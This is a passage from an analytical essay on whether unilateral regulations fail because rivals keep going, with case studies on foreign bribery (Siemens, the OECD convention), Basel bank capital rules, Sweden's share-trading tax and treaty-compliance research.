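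Siemens, the German engineering company, listed its shares in New York in March 2001, which made it subject to the act's accounting rules as well as its ban on bribery. It kept paying bribes, through false consulting contracts and secret bank accounts, to win orders such as railway lines in Venezuela and mobile phone networks in Bangladesh. The SEC counted about $1.4 billion in bribes in the six years after the listing.

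German police raided Siemens's offices in November 2006, and prosecutors in Munich worked with the American authorities. In December 2008 Siemens pleaded guilty in Washington to breaking the accounting rules. It paid $800 million to the American authorities and about the same amount in Germany. The American prosecutors didn't have to prove each bribe in court, because Siemens had recorded the payments as something else and the false records were themselves an offence.

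Siemens had paid bribes, as critics of the 1977 act expected foreign competitors to do. But it also wanted American investors, which brought it under American law, much as European data protection law applies to companies that want European customers. Foreign governments then had an extra reason to enforce their own bans, because otherwise the fines would go to the US Treasury.

### Companies from outside the convention

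Companies from China, Taiwan and Singapore, none of which has joined the convention, remained free to pay the bribes that members' companies stopped paying. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky found unexpected signs that this happened in Vietnam, where companies from both groups compete. They were testing whether the convention reduced bribery by members' companies. They couldn't simply ask managers about bribes, because managers at risk of prosecution would be the most likely to lie.

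They used a list experiment instead. One random group of companies received a list of three harmless things that a company might do to get its business registered, such as hiring a law firm, and reported how many it had done, but not which. A second group got the same list plus a fourth item, paying an "informal charge". The share of companies that paid bribes is then

share = average count with the extra item − average count without it

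The averages were 1.882 and 1.629, so about 25 percent of the companies had paid a bribe, and no manager had to admit it.

The convention's inspections became much tougher in 2010, when they began to cover actual prosecutions. Before then, companies from member countries were more likely to bribe than other companies (30 percent against 21 percent), so the treaty had evidently not stopped them during its first decade. Jensen and Malesky compared companies that registered before and after the change, allowing for differences in industry and size. They estimate that bribery by companies from member countries fell by 19 percentage points relative to bribery by other companies.

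Most of the relative fall came from the other companies, whose bribery rose by 14 points, while bribery by members' companies fell by about 5. If the tougher inspections caused the whole increase, and the two groups were the same size, leakage was 14 ÷ 5, or nearly 3, and the convention increased bribery in Vietnam. But Vietnam's economy was booming after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2007, which may have encouraged all companies to bribe. If the boom caused the whole increase, and members' companies would have increased their bribery just as much without the convention, then the convention prevented 19 points of bribery among them and leakage was zero.

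*Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, the Duke Center for International Development's summary of later work by the pair and two colleagues, supports the first reading and says the increase was large enough to offset the fall. In an article for general readers, Jensen and Malesky called the effect on global bribery "an open question". The survey also leaves out bribes paid through intermediaries, and its results were inconclusive for government contracts, where the largest bribes are likely to be.

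The argument for leakage depends on a bidder's chance of winning. Suppose a contract would bring a profit of $10 million, and a company must pay a $3 million bribe in advance to have a chance at it. If three companies are already bribing, a fourth would have one chance in four, worth $2.5 million, which is less than the bribe, so it stays out. If two of the three stop, the newcomer's chance rises to one in two, worth $5 million, which is enough to justify the bribe.

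Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, tested this argument worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019 but used only the 658 that first came to light outside the company's home country, so that countries wouldn't look more corrupt for vigorously prosecuting their own companies. They sorted pairs of home and host countries, such as Italy and the Philippines for Italian companies operating there, by how much competition the companies faced from companies whose home countries were not under the tougher inspections. Where there was little such competition, they assumed that any change came entirely from members' companies obeying the law.

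| Competition from companies outside the tougher regime | Members' fall in bribery | Others' rise in bribery | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The table gives cases per year for every 1,000 pairs of countries. The three groups are roughly equal in size, so overall leakage is about 0.8. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the method also assumes that members' companies cut their bribery equally in all three groups. Markets with more competition may have had more bribery to cut, in which case some of the measured leakage is compliance. Still, this is the best evidence available that other companies filled the gap in many places.

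Enforcement at home also mattered. In Vietnam, companies from member countries that had investigated or punished foreign bribery reduced their bribes, while those from members that did nothing bribed about as much as before. British companies' bribery fell from 45 percent to 24 percent after Britain passed a strict new law in 2010.

### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening investigations under the act for 180 days, except in special cases, and to write new guidelines. He argued in the order that excessive enforcement made American companies less competitive and so harmed national security. Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025), a law firm's note published the next day, states that bribery was still illegal. Prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges, so a later administration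 could still pursue bribes paid during the pause.

Britain, France and Switzerland didn't follow. In March 2025 their prosecutors set up a taskforce to share expertise and work together on bribery cases. American companies that do business in Britain can also face prosecution under British law.

The Justice Department issued its guidelines in June and resumed enforcement on narrower terms. Prosecutors are to favour cases involving drug cartels, lost business for identifiable American companies, or national security, and to leave routine payments alone. The priority given to American companies' lost business makes foreign companies more likely targets.

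The competitiveness argument was weaker in 2025 than in 1980, because 46 countries had joined the convention. *U.S. Companies Are Losing Out on Deals to Corrupt Competitors*, published by Corporate Compliance Insights, reports a survey in which the share of American companies that said they had lost business to corrupt rivals fell from 44 percent in 2006 to 24 percent in 2015. But China and India have still not joined, and in 2013 the OECD's head said that more than half of the members had enforced the convention little or not at all. Crippa and colleagues, contrary to Trump, conclude that the remedy for leakage is more members and stricter enforcement.

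Federal prosecutors are still bringing bribery cases. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026 to conspiring to bribe Latin American officials. That investigation was more than a decade old, however. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under a newer law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes.

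In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts have nevertheless weakened enforcement and America's leadership against corruption. In *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, Carrier and Carothers (2026) agree that the administration is erasing earlier gains but see sources of resilience at home and abroad. There is no good evidence yet on whether American companies have won more contracts.

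The futility claim was right that other countries would not follow the 1977 act, since America's main competitors went twenty years without a comparable law. It was probably also right that the ban would do little to reduce bribery, because foreign companies could legally pay the bribes that American companies no longer could, and Hines found bribery about as important as before. The GAO's survey leaves some doubt, since most companies reported losing little or no business and may have kept their contracts without paying bribes.

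The inference probably fails, although that took two decades to become clear, and in 1987 a critic could reasonably have said that it was right too. The act's cost to the country as a whole seems to have been modest, and it gave American business a reason to lobby for a treaty that no other large country was seeking. Without the act, American prosecutors would also have had no bribery law to use against Siemens.

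## Bank capital rules and taxes on share trading

Siemens came under American bribery law because it wanted American investors. In the 1980s, large Japanese banks wanted to do business in New York and London, which gave American and British regulators similar leverage over them. Sweden taxed share trading in the same decade but had no leverage over the London brokers who could handle the trades instead.

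### Why American banks feared Japanese competition

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, who take the first losses. A bank with $100 million of loans and $6 million of capital can lose $6 million before its depositors are at risk. Governments set minimum capital levels because one large bank's failure can bring down others, and taxpayers often pay for the rescue.

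Owners expect a higher return than depositors do, so capital is expensive:

extra cost = extra capital × (return owners expect − interest on borrowed money)

If bank owners expect a return of 15 percent a year and depositors expect 8 percent, a bank that must put up $6 million of capital for a $100 million loan pays $210,000 a year more (0.21 percent of the loan) than a foreign competitor that needs only $3 million. Banks competed so hard for large international borrowers that a difference like this could decide who got the business. Economists object that such calculations exaggerate the cost, because a bank with more capital is safer and should be able to borrow more cheaply. But depositors who expect a government rescue have little reason to accept less interest from a safer bank.

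In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up its debt payments, and other Latin American countries soon followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital. Congress wanted them to hold more capital, but it also worried about their foreign competitors. It passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 partly to make regulators seek higher capital requirements in several countries at once, according to Saylor Academy's teaching text *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

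By 1985 American regulators required banks to hold capital worth at least 5.5 percent of their assets. Large Japanese banks reported about half that percentage. American bankers argued that if regulators raised the minimum further, Japanese banks would undercut them and take their customers, and the world's banks would be no safer overall.

By 1988 Japanese banks made more than a third of international loans, and most of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese. Cheap capital was only one reason for their growth. Japan had a huge trade surplus to lend abroad, and the yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which raised the dollar value of everything the banks owned in Japan by the same proportion. The banks were also stronger than they appeared in their accounts, which recorded their shares at purchase prices far below their current value.

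### The accord between Washington and London

Bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries had been meeting in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s but had made slow progress towards a common capital standard. In late 1986 the American regulators and the Bank of England negotiated their own in three months. The Bank of England's notice of 8 January 1987, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US*, justified the agreement on "both prudential and competitive grounds".

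The two countries wanted others to adopt the standard too. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave its main objective as convergence among countries with major banking centres. A foreign bank needed official approval to buy an American bank or open a subsidiary in London, and regulators could judge its application by the new standard, though neither government said it would expel banks that fell short. A bank that dealt in dollars could hardly stay out of New York, and London was the main centre for international lending.

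Supervisors elsewhere noticed the accord at once. In his report for 1986, the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking (1987) listed it among the factors that would affect his work. Japan joined the talks within months. Several European governments resented being left out, but they preferred helping to write a rule to accepting one written by Britain and the United States. The Basel committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

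The accord required

capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8 percent

A loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, a home mortgage 50 percent, a short-term loan to another bank 20 percent, and a loan to a rich country's government zero. For $100 million of each, a bank needed $8 million, $4 million, $1.6 million and nothing in capital. At least half of that capital had to be of the safest kind, mainly shareholders' money. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply. The accord was not legally binding, so each country had to write it into its own rules, which the United States did in 1989, according to the American regulators' *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*.

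### Shared safety or shifted costs

Political scientists disagree about why the other countries accepted the accord. In 1989 Ethan Kapstein described it as a solution to a problem all regulators shared. Each wanted safer banks after the debt crisis, but none wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage, so they needed to act together. On this account, regulators faced a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the accord made every country better off.

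Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Basel accord mainly moved costs from American banks to Japanese ones. American voters were angry about public support for banks that had lent recklessly, and Congress wanted to respond without hurting the banks' business. Imposing the same rule on Japan allowed it to do both. The accord gave Japan little safety that it wanted, but Japan agreed because the alternative was worse.

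The American and British decision to go first, with access to their markets at stake, fits this second account better. But if the aim was to weaken Japanese banks, the accord was a poor way to do it. Japan won the right to count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on its banks' shares as capital. In 1996 the economist John Wagster studied bank share prices around the announcements that led to the accord and found that only Japanese banks' shareholders had made significant gains, of about 30 percent in total. Investors evidently didn't expect the rule to hurt these banks, though it did after the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990 and wiped out much of the capital that Japan had fought to include.

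Both accounts contradict the American bankers' prediction, since Japan adopted a comparable rule within two years of the US–British deal. Japan did not apply the rule very strictly, however. When its banks were full of bad loans in the late 1990s, regulators let them count expected tax savings as capital and choose favorable ways to value the shares they held. Some banks that met the 8 percent minimum on paper were probably insolvent.

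Even so, a group working for the Basel committee found in 1999 that the average capital ratio at large banks in the main member countries had risen from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Pressure from investors may explain part of the rise. Banks also learned to move loans off their books or into categories with low risk weights, and in 2008 many that complied with the rules nearly collapsed. This serious failure had little to do with rivals refusing to follow, since banks in the countries that had pushed for the accord were among the worst offenders.

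For bank capital, the claim was wrong about whether others would comply, about the rule's effect, and in the conclusion it drew. The bankers had a reasonable case against a rule that applied only to them, but American and British regulators had a way to make others adopt it.

### Waiting for the United States

Japan and the United States have swapped roles since the 1980s. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel committee wrote much stricter standards, called Basel III, and agreed the final parts between 2017 and 2019. Japan has applied those parts, but the United States has not. While waiting for the United States, the European Union has delayed some of its own rules and Britain has delayed all of its own.

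The trading rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, have had the longest delays. They set how much capital a bank needs in case the shares, bonds and derivatives it trades fall in price. Banks can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if regulators approve, with their own models.

| | Most of the final Basel III rules | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with relief from any increase until the end of 2029 |
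| Britain | Start in January 2027 | Standard formula in January 2027, banks' own models in January 2028 |
| United States | Final vote expected in December 2026 | Part of the same vote |

The EU postponed its trading rules twice, which used up the delay the law allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, therefore keeps the January 2027 start but lets a bank multiply its requirement by a number that cancels any increase. If the new rules would raise a bank's trading capital from €1 billion to €1.25 billion, the multiplier is 0.8 and the bank stays at €1 billion. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes this as a three-year delay, which is roughly its effect. The European Parliament and the member states had up to six months to veto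 the regulation. According to Wilkes's *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026), the Commission is also planning permanent changes to keep EU banks level with American ones.

Britain has moved its start date for the capital rules from mid-2025 to January 2027. *PS1/26* (2026), the final rules from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, cites British competitiveness and uncertainty about other countries' timing as reasons for the latest year of delay. The rules for banks' own trading models start a year after that, which the regulator attributes to the "very international nature" of trading.

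American regulators proposed a version of Basel III in 2023 that would have raised large banks' requirements by 16 percent, and in 2024 they suggested 9 percent for the very largest (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). They adopted neither. In March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 plan and issued new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026), which would lower requirements by about 5 percent, according to a Chinese news brief (中财网, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The proposals also omit one of Basel III's main safeguards, a limit on how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own models (Wilkes, *Europe's next chore*, 2026), and they had no start date (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal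 Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

European officials dislike the reasoning behind their own delays. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025) announced another delay and quoted the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, as saying that the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom". Sam Woods, who ran the British regulator, also warned against a "race to the bottom" in January 2025, the month his agency delayed its rules by a year, according to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*.

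Britain and the EU each seem willing to apply the trading rules if the other large financial centres do, as in a stag hunt. Waiting for the United States makes sense only if it wants the same thing, but its regulators appear to think that capital requirements were too high to begin with. Britain may be moving toward that view too. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England proposed to cut large banks' requirements by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets, to free up money for lending, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

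American delay did not lead Britain or the EU to drop Basel III altogether. The EU has applied all but the delayed part for almost two years, so it accepted the futility claim only where customers could easily go elsewhere. A pension fund can buy derivatives from a New York bank within minutes, but a French family can't easily get a mortgage from one. Britain's delay, to January 2027, also covers mortgages and other ordinary lending. It is too early to say whether either was right, so the delays don't change the score for the 1988 accord.

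### Sweden's tax on trading

Sweden acted alone in taxing share trading in 1984. In the early 1980s, trade unions and politicians on the left resented the high pay of share traders and wanted the financial sector to contribute more. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, stresses that the tax had political purposes and was not meant to change how the market behaved. No clear warning has turned up from before 1984 that trading would move abroad.

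| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Buyer and seller of shares each pay 0.5 percent |
| July 1986 | The rate doubles to 1 percent each |
| January 1989 | Bonds, bills and their derivatives are taxed too, at much lower rates |
| April 1990 | Parliament's repeal of the tax on bonds takes effect |
| January 1991 | The rates on shares are halved |
| December 1991 | The remaining taxes end |

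The law taxed the services of Swedish brokers. An investor who sold 1,000,000 kronor of shares in the telephone maker Ericsson through a Stockholm broker in late 1986 paid 10,000 kronor in tax, and the buyer paid another 10,000. If both used brokers in London, they paid no tax. Foreign investors could switch brokers with a telephone call. Swedes found it harder to trade abroad, and many traded less.

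Umlauf found that when the rate doubled, the 11 most heavily traded classes of Swedish shares lost about 60 percent of their volume to London, equal to some 30 percent of all trading in Swedish shares. By 1990, about half of all trading in Swedish shares had moved there. Share prices fell when the government announced the tax. Umlauf also found that prices remained as volatile as before, a disappointment for economists who hope such taxes will calm markets.

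The timing suggests that the tax was the main cause of the move, and trading in Stockholm recovered strongly after the repeal. Another reason was that London deregulated its stock market in October 1986. London soon attracted trading in French, German and Dutch shares as well.

The tax on shares raised about 4 billion kronor in 1988. But if half of the trading had moved abroad, the government was collecting only about half of what it could have collected had that trading stayed. It also received less capital gains tax, because people sold shares less often and at lower prices. Critics say this loss offset all the revenue from the tax on shares, which is difficult to prove because share prices depend on so much else.

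The tax on bonds was a much clearer failure. In its first week, trading in bonds fell by 85 percent and trading in bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bonds at a set price on a later date, fell by 98 percent. The government had expected the tax to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it raised an average of about 50 million, or 3 percent of the forecast, and never more than 80 million. Much of this trading didn't have to leave Sweden, because traders could switch to similar contracts the law didn't cover.

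### Why trading abroad doesn't avoid British stamp duty

Britain has taxed share transfers for centuries. The buyer of shares in a UK company normally pays 0.5 percent, regardless of where the trade takes place or the nationality of the buyer or broker.

| Tax on a trade of 1,000,000 | Through a broker at home | Through a broker abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish shares, late 1986 | 20,000 kronor | 0 |
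| UK shares, current rate | £5,000 | £5,000 |

Investors could avoid Sweden's tax by using a broker in another country, because it fell on the broker's service. Britain taxes the change of ownership, which the company has to enter in its register of shareholders. Someone who buys shares in a British company through a New York broker still has to pay the tax to become their legal owner, with the right to dividends and votes. Most trades now pass through an electronic settlement system that collects the tax automatically. Britain controls the legal ownership that foreign buyers need, much as the EU controls access to the European customers that foreign companies want.

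Investors can still avoid the duty in other ways. Under a "contract for difference", a bank pays the investor if a share's price rises and collects from the investor if it falls. The investor never owns the share, so no duty is due, and an exemption usually lets the bank buy shares duty-free to cover itself. Investors can also trade American certificates that represent British shares held by a bank. But Britain generally charges 1.5 percent when someone exchanges existing shares for these certificates, so an investor exchanging £1,000,000 of shares pays £15,000, as much as the duty on three ordinary trades of that size.

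The British duty discourages trading, and it lowers share prices because buyers know that the next buyer will have to pay it too. Since November 2025 the government has waived it for three years on shares in newly listed companies, hoping to attract them to London. Yet the duty raises more than £3 billion a year without any agreement by other countries to tax their own shares.

For the Swedish tax, the futility claim was right about behaviour, probably right about effect, and right in its inference. Britain had no comparable tax on trades in Swedish shares, about half of the trading left, and Sweden would have done better without the law. But a country can tax share trading even if other countries don't. Sweden could have taxed transfers of Swedish companies' shares wherever the trade took place, as Britain did with British companies' shares, and investors would then have saved nothing by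 trading in London.

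## How often the claim was right, and under what conditions

The futility claim was right on all three questions in only two cases, Sweden's tax and the American satellite controls. The table below gives the verdicts on all twelve cases, with "Yes" meaning the claim was right. It has thirteen rows because CFCs have two, one for when the United States acted alone and one for after it joined a treaty.

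| Restriction | Behaviour | Effect | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFC spray cans, 1978 | Yes | Probably no | No |
| Montreal Protocol on CFCs, 1987 | No | No | No |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Probably yes | No |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | No | No | No |
| Human embryo editing | No | No | No |
| European data protection | Partly | No | Probably no |
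| Encryption export controls | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Satellite export controls | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| AI chip export controls (provisional) | No | Unclear | Probably no |
| Foreign bribery | Yes | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Bank capital | No | No | No |
| Swedish tax on share trading | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |

The claim was right about rivals' behaviour six times, about the effect four times and in its inference three times. These totals count a "probably yes" as a yes and a "probably no" as a no.

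The prediction that rivals would carry on was right in six of the 13 cases, but the advice to forgo the rule was right in only three of those, where the restraining country would have done better without it. Encryption was one of the three, mainly because the controls weakened security at home. In the other seven cases, rivals followed at least in part, and the restraining country would have done no better without the rule.

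### How much the definitions matter

| Version of the test | Behaviour | Effect | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Rivals have 5 years to follow | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Rivals have 25 years to follow | 4 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Strict test of a "comparable" rule | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Every doubtful verdict goes to the claim | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
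| Every doubtful verdict goes against the claim | 6 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Without the three joint agreements | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Only the behaviour question has a deadline. Shortening it to five years changes nothing, because most of the rivals that followed did so quickly. Extending it to 25 years removes two of the cases where the claim was right. Europe agreed to the Montreal Protocol within ten years of the American ban on CFC spray cans, but the treaty's limits took effect in 1989, just after the original deadline. The treaty on foreign bribery came twenty years after the American law. The longer deadline doesn't change the other four cases, because the Soviet Union had already cheated and the American and Swedish governments had already relaxed or repealed the other three rules.

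The meaning of "comparable" matters much more. If a rival's rule counts only when it is about as demanding as the original and the rival enforces it properly, the claim is right about behaviour in ten cases out of thirteen. China's data law fails this test because it barely restrains the police. Japan's lenient treatment of its banks also fails, as do the Dutch and Japanese chip controls, which left China able to buy older machines. Compliance with the chemical weapons ban fails too, because Syria cheated and Russia probably did. The three exceptions to the claim are genetic engineering, embryo editing and the Montreal Protocol. Europe went further than the Protocol required, although China and India had ten extra years to comply.

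So people who think adversaries never really comply and people who think they usually comply eventually can cite the same history. They would disagree much less about whether the rules were worth having.

The verdicts on effect are the least certain. All four of the claim's successes there are only probable, since each depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The count could fall to zero if all four are wrong, or rise to seven if every doubtful case is settled in the claim's favour. The errors probably don't all run in one direction, but the true count could easily be two or six. The verdicts on the inference are more stable, and even on the most generous reading the claim is right in fewer than half the cases. The date of judgement also matters, because ten years after the American bribery law was passed, a critic could reasonably have counted it as a fourth success.

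One could exclude the Montreal Protocol, the chemical weapons treaty and the bank capital accord because the futility claim is mainly an argument against acting alone. Without them, the claim is right about adversaries' behaviour in six cases out of ten, but the inference that regulation is therefore futile still fails in seven.

### Which conditions made the difference

The advice to drop a rule was mostly bad when the rule was worth having even if rivals didn't comply. The United States lost almost nothing by giving up germ weapons, and spray cans worked without CFCs, so both decisions made sense whatever the Soviet Union and Europe did. Sweden and the American satellite industry lost business and got little in return. This pattern is nearly circular, because if a rule is worth having without rivals' compliance, their noncompliance is not a good reason to drop it. But a government can often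 tell in advance whether a rule is worth having alone. In 1969, Nixon's staff could see, without knowing what the Soviet Union would do, that germ weapons had little military use. The rules on bribery and bank capital fit the pattern less well. In both cases, acting alone threatened to make American companies lose business, and the rules proved worthwhile largely because other countries later adopted them.

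The effect depended most on access to a large market. With the Montreal Protocol, data protection and bank capital, foreigners needed something the regulators controlled, and rivals cancelled less than half of the benefit in each case. Barrett (2024) gives another example, the ship pollution treaty MARPOL, which opens ports only to ships that meet certain technical standards. Pressure on the remaining countries grows as more join. Reputation can work in a similar way. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), banks and regulators in poorer countries favour international standards partly to impress foreign investors and regulators.

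Siemens is a counterexample. It wanted American investors, yet it kept paying bribes for years after listing its shares in New York, so this kind of leverage achieves little until somebody enforces the rule. Genetic engineering is the opposite exception, because other countries wrote similar guidelines without needing access to an American market. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cautions on theoretical grounds that linking trade to a shared problem produces, at best, a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which countries can get stuck outside the agreement, each waiting for the others to join.

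In finance, Simmons (2001) argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that harmonisation depends on whether other countries have a reason to copy the dominant financial centres and whether those centres suffer if they don't. Her argument fits the two financial cases here. American regulators worried about thinly capitalised Japanese banks and could make it costly for them to stay that way. Sweden wasn't a dominant centre, and London gained by not copying it.

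For export controls, the obvious condition is whether buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere. They could for satellites and eventually for encryption, but they can't for the best AI chips. The lack of an equivalent explains why allied suppliers didn't fill the gap left by the chip controls. It doesn't explain the controls' overall effect, because smuggling and renting chips may have made up half of the shortfall without any rival supplier. Encryption is also a partial exception, because for several years most people used whatever encryption came with their American browser, even though hundreds of foreign products existed.

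Ease of movement is a good explanation for why Sweden's tax failed, since investors could avoid it by phoning a different broker. But it doesn't explain well why only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, since a clinic could set up in any lenient country.

Climate policy isn't in the count, so it offers a separate check on how much activity moves. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage in 14 manufacturing sectors across 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3 percent and the average 14 percent, with higher rates in basic metals and in small open economies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, another OECD paper, estimates leakage in cement and steel at around 13 percent. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* reviews studies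 of actual results, which found leakage through electricity sales between American states and through relocated investment. It reports mixed evidence on trade in goods.

These averages are far below the one-half threshold. One reason, according to *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, is that companies can't easily relocate factories and have many other reasons for being where they are. The difficulty of moving a factory doesn't limit share trading or bribery, which don't depend on one.

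Detecting a violation doesn't always stop it. After scientists noticed that somebody was making CFC-11 again, the Chinese authorities closed illegal plants. Inspectors proved that Syria was using chemical weapons, but Assad kept using them. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether a government with power over the violators wanted to stop them.

Economic theory suggests that compliance should be easy to secure once countries have a reason to stay in a treaty. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the worst a member can do is behave exactly as it would outside the treaty. A credible punishment that deters this will also deter smaller violations, which need only smaller punishments. When Russia threatened to break the Montreal Protocol, the other members deterred it by hinting at trade restrictions. But the argument assumes that members can detect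 violations, and the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years.

Only the Montreal Protocol paid holdouts on a large scale, and China and India both joined. But China joined the chemical weapons treaty without such a fund, and Japan accepted the bank capital accord in return for a concession on how to count its banks' shares. Barrett doubts that payments do much alone. In his view, the Montreal payments mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts in poorer countries. The payments also helped make the threat of trade sanctions fair to countries that had little interest of their own in solving the problem.

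### What studies of treaties have found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used methods from medicine, where reviewers collect every study of a treatment and pool the results. According to an interview with one of them, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

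Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The pooled studies showed no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. In those five fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial penalties and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Agreements among fewer countries tended to do better.

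These results don't show that the futility claim is right, because a treaty that requires nothing can achieve nothing without any rival cheating. The review also includes human rights treaties, and a government that stops torturing prisoners doesn't give its rivals an advantage. Poirier and Hoffman add that some treaties may lack good studies. The finding about enforcement is more relevant, because it matches what happened with the Montreal Protocol and Siemens.

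The exception for trade and finance makes sense in theory. Barrett and Dannenberg say cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on a shared problem such as climate change. A country that breaks a trade deal can lose the deal's benefits, but nobody can exclude it from a stable climate. This may be why, as Nautilus reports, trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. The bank capital accord fits this finding, though it wasn't a treaty.

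The review also found larger effects soon after governments signed a treaty than after it took legal force. It suggests that negotiation itself changes what governments regard as normal. Another explanation is that governments sign when they are about to change their behaviour anyway.

In the early 1990s several scholars noticed that countries mostly kept their treaty commitments even though hardly anyone punished violations, and concluded that punishment was unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties ask little of them. They compared the mistake to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rarely rehearses may play as accurately as a better one by choosing easier music.

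Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. Each can cheat by raising its own tariff again, and the other can respond by suspending the deal. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of ending it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

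The history of arms control gives this argument some support. SALT II, a Soviet–American agreement of 1979, would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent, according to Downs and colleagues. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members cheated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically. The missile treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they made deep cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so it is hard to say what the treaties changed.

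The argument considerably weakens the inferences we can draw from the "no" answers in the behaviour column. Other countries had their own reasons to be careful with genetic engineering and edited embryos, so their caution is little evidence of whether they would accept a rule that harmed their interests. But the futility claim is still wrong if rivals comply because the rule suits them, since it predicts that they won't comply.

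Downs and colleagues also apply the argument to the Montreal Protocol, since most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They quote an early estimate by Barrett that the treaty may have added little. The objection is fair for the first years, but CFC production was close to its record level in 1987, and governments later agreed to a complete phase-out. Barrett also points out that a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the lack of visible punishment does not show that threats played no part.

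Later research has not settled the dispute. In one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74, as Downs and colleagues would expect. So governments sometimes accept demanding rules, if those rules come with penalties. But three treaties on air pollution, signed between 1985 and 1991, seem to have worked without strong enforcement. By one estimate, ten years after each treaty, the countries that ratified it emitted 18 to 22 percent less of the pollutant than a comparison group built to show what would have happened without ratification. Earlier studies had found little or no effect.

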